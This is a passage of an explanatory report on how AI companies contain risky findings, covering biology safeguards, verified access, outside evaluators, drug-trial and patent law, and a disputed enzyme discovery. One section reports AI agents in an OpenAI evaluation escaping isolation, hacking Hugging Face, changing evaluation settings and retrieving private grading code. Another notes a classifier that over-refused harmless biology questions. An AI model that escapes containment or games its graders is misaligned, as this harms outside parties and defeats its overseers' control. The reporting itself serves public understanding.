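The lead in code-breaking could be longer than Raschka's figure, which measures general performance. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Somebody also has to set a capable model the problem of finding a weakness and pay for the computing, which could be expensive.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The companies paused only their cryptography research and presumably kept improving their general models, so the two months can't simply be subtracted from the 90 days. But a Chinese laboratory that worked on code-breaking throughout the pause would have gained ground in that field.

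Security researchers already have a routine for handling secrets that will eventually get out. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics takes longer to fix, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Even so, a few months of secrecy are valuable if defenders use the time.

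### Restricting biology in public models

In biology, a few months may not be enough. Organisations can replace an encryption standard, but a vaccine against a new disease can take years to develop. AI companies therefore put more effort into restricting their models' abilities, so that fewer people can produce a dangerous finding.

Much biology is **dual-use research**, which can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Vaccine developers, for example, may have to study the virus they want to stop. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for prioritizing biology. A biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and lab materials and equipment have become easier to obtain, so lack of knowledge is a more important barrier than it used to be.

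The evidence in 2025 was mixed. In planning exercises of up to two days, people who had Claude without its safeguards scored much higher than people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with eight participants and basic procedures found no sign that Claude helped. Anthropic called its protections at the time precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out the danger.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's tests showed Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic therefore released the model with almost all biology requests blocked. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, sends any restricted request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

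Fable 5's restrictions caught many harmless questions. AIChief reports that the model declined to discuss mitochondria, the energy-supplying parts of a cell that every biology student learns about. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers soon after launch. Anthropic said it had expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

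In August 2026 the company retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. In its tests, this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Students, patients and doctors benefited most. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Access for vetted researchers

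Anthropic gets around this problem through **verified access**, in which a company opens restricted abilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including the powerful Mythos models, with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic is also working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-science research, and has enrolled the first participants. According to the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, researchers can join the verification programme only by invitation.

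OpenAI did something similar when it announced its Astra model in September 2026. It said the model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Verified access is a compromise between keeping an ability in-house and releasing it to everyone. A drug maker can use the stronger model in its own laboratory, while the AI company can still see the requests and cut off access. But an invitation-only programme favours institutions the company already knows. A good scientist at a small university in a poorer country may wait much longer for access than one at a large drug maker. The company's own biologists can get access more easily because it already knows them and can supervise their work.

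Checking someone's identity is also much easier than checking their purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking accounts whose work could support the development of biological weapons. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes five case studies involving infectious diseases and toxins. The users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In 30 days of activity, the company identified about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning.

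Anthropic could not tell whether the working scientists in the case studies meant harm or had legitimate scientific aims, and it did not name them or their institutions. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Disguising research is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country might do it just to get access to a useful tool.

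Such cases are hard to judge because harmful users are rare. Suppose, for example, that 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them intend harm. A screening system that catches 99% of the harmful users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 1,010 people, of whom about ten are dangerous. The company would then have to investigate about 1,000 innocent scientists or accept a high chance of missing the ten.

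According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the biological cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Effective restrictions would produce this result, but Fable 5 came out only partway through the period examined, December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic also sends Fable's restricted requests to an Opus model, so that weaker model needs good monitoring of its own.

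The cases do support central control in one respect. Anthropic could see a pattern of requests that it says governments and international bodies cannot see. If the same scientists had used an open-weight model on their own computers, probably nobody would have noticed. Very strict limits on public models could therefore push researchers towards models that nobody monitors.

### When the model itself gets out

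The calculation of leak risk covers leaks by people but not the possibility that an AI model breaks out of the system it was put in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

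The agents got past barriers inside OpenAI as well as those separating them from the outside world. According to the company, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

OpenAI ran the test, controlled the computers and could have stopped it at any time. These are the main advantages claimed for in-house work. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The break-in harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the experiment. Logs and the power to stop a test are useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and people cannot watch more than 1,000 agents as they work.

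Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that some Anthropic and OpenAI employees have considered keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still act in ways its developers do not expect, and a spy can still steal it. Internal use may also add risks, because employees often give a model access to valuable code and computers, and fewer outsiders can look for its faults.

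Secrecy also leaves the company to judge its own conduct. Its managers can call a finding dangerous when they mainly want to keep it from competitors, or call a project safe because they want the results. Unless outsiders can see the records, nobody can tell which reason was decisive.

### Outside assessors inside the company

As a compromise, a company can keep the research in-house and bring in a few outsiders to examine it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

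OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessors add little to the risk of a leak. In the example of 200 people who each have a 0.05% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, adding six assessors raises the total yearly risk from 9.5% to 9.8%. In return, they make it harder for the company to hide a mistake. A partner's laboratory can provide a similar check, but it usually sees only its own project. An assessor with an employee's access could notice that two apparently harmless projects would be dangerous together.

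The agreed scope could leave out the work that most needs examining. METR specialises in what AI models can do and how they behave, so a company would need other experts to inspect a laboratory that handles viruses or to check a new attack on a cipher. Qualified assessors are also scarce. METR already works inside both companies, and if it missed a problem at one, it might well miss the same problem at the other.

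Redactions are a harder problem because a company that has good reason to remove the details of an encryption weakness from a report could also remove evidence of how badly it had guarded them. One remedy is to give the full report to a government agency and publish a shorter version. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models, and reports that the administration has already privately rejected or pulled back several of them. Such checks may be strict, but the public cannot judge whether they are fair or effective.

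The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. They can investigate and report, but the company still decides whether to stop a project.

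## Which laws and liabilities come with each arrangement?

Several government agencies can order an AI company to stop a project, though an invited evaluator cannot. Which agency can do so depends on what the company is handling, who paid for the work and which organisation took legal responsibility for it.

### In the laboratory

The strictest American laboratory rules cover select agents, a list of several dozen dangerous germs and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Companies, universities and contractors must all register with the government before they hold, use or transfer any of them. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

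In a partnership, only the laboratory that physically holds the agent has to register, so an AI company that sends the laboratory designs and receives measurements does not. The rules also cover some DNA and RNA from which a listed virus could grow, but not a computer file containing the sequence.

If an institution receives money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, the NIH's guidelines apply to all such research there, including projects that an AI company pays for. The institution needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside, and since June 2025 it has had to publish the committee's minutes. Much routine work in harmless bacteria is exempt.

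A private laboratory without NIH money does not have to follow the guidelines unless a local law requires it to, as in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The same experiment could therefore need a committee's approval at a university but not at a nearby company laboratory. The company still has to protect its workers, and California has detailed rules for laboratories that handle airborne germs. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its laboratory, the law on genetically modified organisms applies to everyone, regardless of funding.

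In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that widened the American gap. He directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research (work that could make a germ more harmful or contagious) until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the new terms can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer.

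The order also gave officials until August 2025 to replace the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and until September to replace the policy on dual-use research. Both deadlines passed without a replacement, so a university has to ask each funder which rules it applies. For research without federal money, the order called only for a strategy and proposals for new laws, because a president cannot impose most such duties on private laboratories without legislation.

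A university therefore risks far more than an AI company on a project that might count as gain-of-function research. One mistake could cost it grants for unrelated work, so it has good reason to refuse the project or insist on its own review.

### From mice to patients

Anthropic's muscular dystrophy programme shows how the duties grow. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July 2026 and made its two projects Anthropic's first internal drug programmes. The muscular dystrophy candidate is a bispecific antibody, a protein that binds two things at once, here a muscle cell and the structure around it.

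The programme has reached the stage of testing in mice, where drug law imposes few requirements. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the US government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts a drug intended only for laboratory tests or research animals from the rules on human trials if the sender meets certain shipping conditions. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research, but a university with federal health funding must still have a committee approve the work.

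The animal safety studies that come next are more demanding because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects them to follow its regulations on good laboratory practice. These require a written plan, preserved raw data and a quality assurance unit separate from the people running the study. Early experiments to find out whether a drug has any use are exempt. If Anthropic hires a laboratory for a safety study, it must tell the laboratory that the regulations apply. Some of the 11 laboratories that Mithril used may not be equipped to meet these requirements.

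Human trials need a **sponsor**, the person or organisation that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor may not start the trial until an investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect, which normally happens 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects. A company that uses its own employees to run the trial is still the sponsor. These dystrophies begin in childhood, and trials in children need extra safeguards, including a parent's permission.

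The sponsor chooses qualified doctors, monitors the trial and reports dangers, but it may transfer any or all of these duties to a contract research organisation. The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*, requires the transfer to be in writing, and the sponsor keeps every duty the document leaves out. The sponsor must also tell the FDA who the contractor is and which duties it has taken on, according to FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4*. The contractor then answers to the FDA for those duties.

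A stricter international guideline, which the FDA published as guidance in 2025, allows a sponsor to delegate tasks but holds the sponsor ultimately responsible for patients' safety and reliable data. Guidance isn't legally binding as a regulation is, but a sponsor that never checked its contractor would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

If the antibody holds up, trials could begin in late 2028, and Anthropic would have three main options.

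| Duty | Anthropic sponsors the trial and runs it | Anthropic sponsors it and hires a contractor | Anthropic licenses the antibody to a drug maker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing the IND | Anthropic | Anthropic, though the contractor may prepare it | Drug maker |
| Monitoring the trial | Anthropic | Contractor, if the contract lists this duty | Drug maker |
| Reporting dangers to the FDA | Anthropic | Contractor, if the contract lists this duty | Drug maker |
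| Treating patients and obtaining consent | Trial doctors | Trial doctors | Trial doctors |

Anthropic has not announced which option it will take. Its focus on preclinical work suggests that it might license the antibody, but the company reportedly wants Claude to be involved through human trials. Anthropic could do that as a drug maker's supplier, without becoming the trials' sponsor.

Becoming a sponsor would also limit what Anthropic may publish. A sponsor may share scientific findings, including in the press, but may not promote an unapproved drug as safe or effective. Anthropic's posts about drug research also advertise Claude. A post that presented early trial results as proof that Claude can make a working medicine could break this rule, even though Anthropic was selling Claude and not the drug.

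### Would an AI company have to report a danger it found in licensed data?

Jake Taylor-King of Relation Therapeutics also had a legal reason for refusing to license data to Anthropic. He argued that if Anthropic found a safety signal in the data (a hint that a drug harms people), it would have to report the signal to the FDA.

The July 2026 text of eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires the sponsor of a drug's trials to send safety reports. An AI company that only licenses data is not the sponsor, so this duty does not apply to it. The rules for drugs already on the market similarly bind the company that holds the approval and the firms named on the label. If the drug has never been in a human trial, there is no sponsor and no duty to send these reports.

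The worry still has some basis, because a trial sponsor must promptly review all relevant safety information it receives from any source, including unpublished work. It must also report findings that suggest a significant risk to people, including those from animal and test-tube studies, "whether or not conducted by the sponsor". If the data's owner sponsors a trial, it therefore can't ignore findings the AI company shares with it.

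The sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If an unexpected reaction killed a patient or threatened a patient's life, the sponsor must report within seven days of first receiving the information. FDA's summary, *IND application reporting safety reports*, counts the 15 days from first receipt instead. The regulation is the binding text, but a cautious sponsor would use the earlier deadline.

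A sponsor must report a suspected reaction only if evidence suggests that the drug caused it, but it would have to review every alarm from a model. Suppose a model checks 1,000 possible side effects, of which ten are real. If it finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it raises about 59 alarms. A sponsor that shared its data would therefore have to review about 50 false alarms.

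The AI company would have a duty of its own if, for example, it agreed by contract to take over safety reporting. Supplying software does not by itself transfer that duty. But the federal definition of a contract research organisation gives "evaluation of reports" as an example of the work, so an AI company that sells safety review as a service should check what it has agreed to.

The other situation arises if the AI company sponsors a trial. Suppose Anthropic is testing its antibody in patients and holds another firm's confidential data, which show that antibodies with the same muscle target damage the heart. Even with a confidentiality clause, Anthropic would have to consider those data in assessing its own drug's safety, and might have to report them. Taylor-King's claim could therefore become partly true if Anthropic becomes a sponsor. A data owner can prepare for this by requiring immediate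 notice of any safety finding.

### Patients' data

HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the firms that handle patient data for them, but usually not drug makers. An AI company that analyses records for a hospital becomes the hospital's "business associate", and regulators can fine the company directly. The company may use the records only as its contract and the law allow, so it cannot train a general model on them just because it has them.

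For its own research, the company generally needs patients' written permission, a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, or records with identifying details removed. If it instead recruited volunteers and took samples in its own laboratory, HIPAA would probably not apply, but state privacy laws would. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, could also act if the company broke its promises to the volunteers.

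Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of bulk human data to China and several other countries. For genome data, it applies to anonymous records too, once they cover more than 100 Americans. Some drug trials are exempt, but an AI company needs to check whether the rule applies before it sends human samples to a Chinese contract laboratory.

The best-known case of an AI company using patient data is from Britain. The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, found that the hospitals had broken data protection law. They had not told patients enough about this use, and the regulator was not satisfied that the tests needed so many records.

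The finding was against the Royal Free alone. In law the hospitals were the data controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and DeepMind was the processor, which follows the controller's instructions. The regulator imposed no fine and let the hospitals keep using the app if they corrected the problems. DeepMind still received years of bad publicity, and a patient later sued it and Google on behalf of the whole group of patients. The courts rejected the claim, most recently in December 2024.

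Processors now face more legal risk, because the European data protection law that took effect in 2018, and Britain's version of it, give them duties of their own. If a company and a hospital decide together how to use the data, they are joint controllers. If both harm a patient, the patient can claim the full damages from either, and the one that pays must then recover the other's share.

### Rules for the model itself

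An AI company can hand over a clinical trial to a partner, but not the duties that come with developing a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert help with a biological weapon.

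The law covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. An AI company that lets an unreleased model plan experiments in its own laboratory should include that use in its assessment. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size.

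Under SB 53, giving the same model to a university or drug maker normally counts as deployment, and the company must publish a report about the model first. The law makes an exception when the outsider's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A joint drug project would probably not qualify, even if the AI company learned a lot from it.

The EU's AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A program that only predicts protein structures for researchers could qualify, but Claude and GPT-6 could not, because their developers sell them for general use. The act also exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

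It is not clear whether the EU AI Act's rules cover a powerful model that a company uses only to find drugs and never sells. The act's introductory text suggests that the rules may not apply to a model used only internally if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that it sells the drug and not the model, but a regulator could answer that the drug would not exist without the model.

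**Export controls** can interrupt research under any arrangement. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A partner in the middle of a project would have had to wait 19 days or switch models. A contract with an AI company should state who bears the risk of such a delay.

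Export law can also apply to in-house research, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export. Research is generally exempt if the scientists intend to publish it and have not agreed to keep any of it secret. A university can lose this exemption by agreeing to keep an AI company's results secret. A company laboratory can also qualify, but only for work it is willing to publish.

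### Mergers and partnerships

Buyers must notify American competition authorities of many large acquisitions and wait for review. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, but for deals below about $535 million, the requirement also depends on the size of the two companies. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million, may therefore not have needed a filing if the start-up had few assets and little revenue. The authorities can still investigate a deal that does not require a filing.

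Partnerships can also need merger review. American rules treat an exclusive licence to a drug patent as an acquisition if it transfers all the commercially significant rights, even when the patent holder keeps the right to help develop the drug. If Anthropic took such a licence instead of buying a company, it could still have to notify the authorities.

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff were concerned that such deals could make it harder to switch suppliers, limit other firms' access to computing and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the report did not examine scientific partnerships. But a deal that gives one drug maker early access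 to a model, in return for data that nobody else may use, could raise the same concerns.

American law also gives joint research some protection from antitrust damages. Partners that notify the authorities of a research venture within 90 days of signing can limit any later damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The protection covers only what they disclosed, and it does not allow them to fix prices or divide up diseases between them.

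### Who owns an invention, and who invented it?

If two organisations own an American patent together and have no contract about it, each can use the invention without paying the other. Each can also license it to anyone, including the other's competitors. But both must normally join a lawsuit against an infringer, so either can block the case by refusing. A scientist who contributed to a single claim in a patent may own a share of the whole patent.

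The wording of employment and visitor agreements can decide who owns an invention. A Stanford University researcher who had agreed to assign future inventions to the university later visited the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a technique. While there, the researcher signed a form that immediately assigned any inventions from the visit to Cetus. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled against Stanford, leaving Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business, with rights in an HIV test. The case matters to Anthropic because the company is openly recruiting visiting researchers, as 龙 reports.

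When AI contributes to an invention, it can also be unclear whether the invention has an inventor at all. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. The US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind.

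This test is awkward for work that a model does almost alone, such as Claude's antibody designs for Divergence Labs. A scientist who only asked for an antibody against a certain target probably did not conceive the exact molecule that worked. Someone who chose the part of the target to attack, rejected the early designs and changed the sequence has a much better claim to have conceived it. A molecule that no human conceived cannot have a valid patent, and competitors could copy it.

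An in-house team can keep one record of every prompt, choice and experiment. In a partnership, the evidence of who the inventors were may be split between the AI company, which has the model's logs, and the drug maker, whose scientists made the choices. Each company would also like its own employees to be the inventors. Patent offices let owners correct an honest mistake about inventors, but a correction doesn't help if there was no human inventor.

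### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks when it sold shares to the public in 2026. Its 335-page prospectus included 93 pages of risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One risk is that models could improve too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, leading to accidents, government intervention or damage to its reputation.

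According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns that misuse of AI in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks that have already happened. It also warns that its models do more and more of its research, and that a model that behaved badly in internal use could undermine that work. An in-house laboratory that relied on such a model could collect wrong results for some time before anyone noticed.

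The prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could pay for a catastrophic AI accident. Ordinary insurance for clinical trials is easier to buy. The risk of an AI accident comes from Anthropic's models and would remain if the company closed its laboratory.

News coverage has focused more on these dramatic risks than on failed drugs or injured patients, but the ordinary risks matter most to a specialist firm. Absci, an American company that designs antibodies with AI, warns investors that setbacks in development or approval could harm it, whether the setbacks are its own or its partners'.

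Anthropic's claims about discoveries are themselves a legal risk. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the company's prospectus on a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The careful wording is sensible, because investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. The same liability applies to a partner's results if Anthropic repeats them in the prospectus.

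### Does partnering reduce exposure?

Some duties move to a partner completely. If a drug maker becomes the sponsor, or an outside laboratory holds the only sample of a dangerous virus, the AI company does not have the legal duties of that role, but it keeps its duties as the model's developer. Partnering also creates new legal risks, such as joint liability for patient data, patent disputes and claims for breach of contract.

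Lawsuits do not always follow the contract's division of responsibility. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. His family sued the university, its researchers and a biotechnology company that the lead scientist had founded, and the parties settled. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington that employed one of the researchers each agreed to pay the US government more than $500,000.

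An outside partner can reduce an AI company's expected loss by making an accident less likely and by paying for part of the damage. Suppose a company running a trial itself has a 2% chance of an accident that costs $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million. An experienced partner has a 1% chance, which cuts the expected loss to $1 million. If the partner also promises to pay for any accident but has only $20 million, and a court makes the AI company pay the remaining $80 million, the AI company's expected loss is $800,000.

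Of the $1.2 million that the AI company saves, $1 million comes from the partner's skill and $200,000 from the partner's promise to pay. If the partner were no more careful than the AI company, the promise would only split the same risk between them, and the AI company would still expect to lose $1.6 million. Partnering reduces the total exposure when the partner is better at the dangerous part of the work. For the muscular dystrophy programme, this favours licensing the antibody to a drug maker with trial experience before the first patient receives it. If Anthropic remains the sponsor and hires a contractor, it can still benefit from the contractor's skill, but it keeps every duty that the contract doesn't list.

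## Who checks the results, who gets the credit and who can use them?

Contracts can settle who owns a patent or who pays for an accident, but they help less in deciding whether a discovery is real, or who made it first when the people involved never signed one. Both questions came up within a week after Anthropic announced a finding from its own biology laboratory for the first time.

### What the agents found

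On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against viruses, and scientists use them to copy and edit genes.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they gave this search to a language model because standard software sorts DNA sequences by features chosen beforehand and misses oddities its designers did not think of. A human expert might notice these oddities, but the databases hold billions of sequences and double in size about every four years.

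*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which a team gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, they collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

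The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then directed further analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. The scientists did the laboratory work themselves.

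Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but ART lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

The laboratory tests showed that cells make separate short RNAs from the row of repeats. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on these RNAs or that it helps the virus. According to Anthropic, the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART further, but for now the comparison with CRISPR is based on ART's layout.

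### The Copenhagen team's unpublished work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the system. He and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing their findings, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites a *New York Times* report. They first found the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, viruses with unusually large genomes, and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Mestre said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year.

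Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Mestre told a Turkish news agency that the two groups had found the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

The team had also shared its work with Claude. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) adds that Mestre discussed unpublished studies with Claude, and that extensions let Claude read parts of the team's Google Drive and Slack messages.

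Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point is consistent with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. On the second, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly on data from users who had opted in. The ART search ran on a later model, Claude Mythos 5, so both statements about training can be true if the reply concerned only that model.

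Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, although Sabah's headline used the words "stolen scientific discovery". He said he could not tell whether Claude had used his team's data, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

He also objected to the word "autonomous". He said Anthropic's scientists had set a narrow problem and the agents worked on a dataset that experts had already prepared. Even if Claude reached the result independently, he would call it AI-assisted research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to this view when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

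### How could a company show that it worked independently?

Anthropic sells a research tool to biologists and now competes with them for discoveries. Unlike a microscope maker, it may hold years of conversations about its customers' unpublished work. Any scientist who has used Claude could raise Mestre's question about a future discovery, and the same applies to OpenAI and Google.

Whether two teams found the same repeats independently affects both who gets credit and how well the finding is supported. If they did, each has confirmed the other's observation, but if one team's notes guided the other, there is only one observation.

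The coincidence looks more suspicious if the search was unlikely to find ART without help. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that the Copenhagen material reached the model at 5%, and a search with this material would find ART 90% of the time. If a search without it would succeed half the time, the announcement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 9%. If a search without it would succeed 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 83%. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems." If he is right, ART was probably fairly easy to find, which makes the coincidence less suspicious and the discovery less impressive.

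Anthropic could measure this by repeating the search, say 20 times, with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team told Claude anything about the repeats. Several successes would be strong evidence of independence, but failure would prove little because an older model may be worse at the task.

Anthropic took a similar precaution in its earlier protein-binder tests. It included two targets from recent competitions so that Claude could not rely on successful designs in its training data or online, and it told the model to check that its designs were original. An open-ended search is harder to protect this way because nobody knows beforehand what it will find.

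Other evidence can help, but each kind covers only part of the problem.

| What an outsider would want to know | Evidence | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents read someone's private files during the search? | Complete logs of every file and website they opened | Anything the model had learned in training |
| Did the model learn from customers' unpublished work? | An auditor's search of the training data; repeat runs with an older model | Ideas that someone had paraphrased |
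| Did employees steer the search towards a known answer? | The original prompt, earlier drafts of it and records of who opened customers' conversations | Advice that staff had picked up in conversation |
| Who had the result first? | Dated deposits from both sides | Whether either side had seen the other's work |

Yoon and colleagues use as evidence session transcripts that show an agent examining the DNA and recognising the repeats. They traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude noticed the pattern in the sequence itself, but it cannot rule out that something in the training data had made the agent more likely to look there.

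A **dated deposit** lets scientists prove later what they knew on a given date, without revealing it at the time. In 1610 Galileo sent colleagues a scrambled sentence about Saturn, and later unscrambled it to show that he had made the observation first. Today a team can publish a hash of its notes, a short code computed from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. An AI company could deposit its prompts and logs with an outside body before its scientists read the results.

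Only an **outside audit** can examine the training data, which AI companies keep secret. An auditor could search it for the word "jumbotrons", the names of the genes and sentences from the Copenhagen drafts, then publish the results without releasing the data.

Anthropic has allowed outside scrutiny of this kind in its safety work. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the non-profit evaluator METR examined the company's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from one of its models automating research. METR saw material that the public had not, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An audit of the ART discovery would also need a biologist, but the safety review is a precedent for an outsider reading private records and disagreeing in public.

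In the news agency interview that Sabah carried, Mestre said that to prevent such disputes, companies should tell researchers clearly how long their data is kept and ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear default settings. He also wants companies to keep the data a model processes while helping a user firmly separate from its training data, and to let users audit the controls over connected services.

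A partnership would provide some of this evidence automatically, because a university that takes part from the start has its own copies of the prompts, messages and measurements. But the university could not see the training data either. It would also share the credit for a discovery, so it might not look very hard for earlier work by others.

### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, outsiders can verify a result without trusting the company that produced it. In Lean, the language in which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem, an author writes the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel, which anyone can run, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions.

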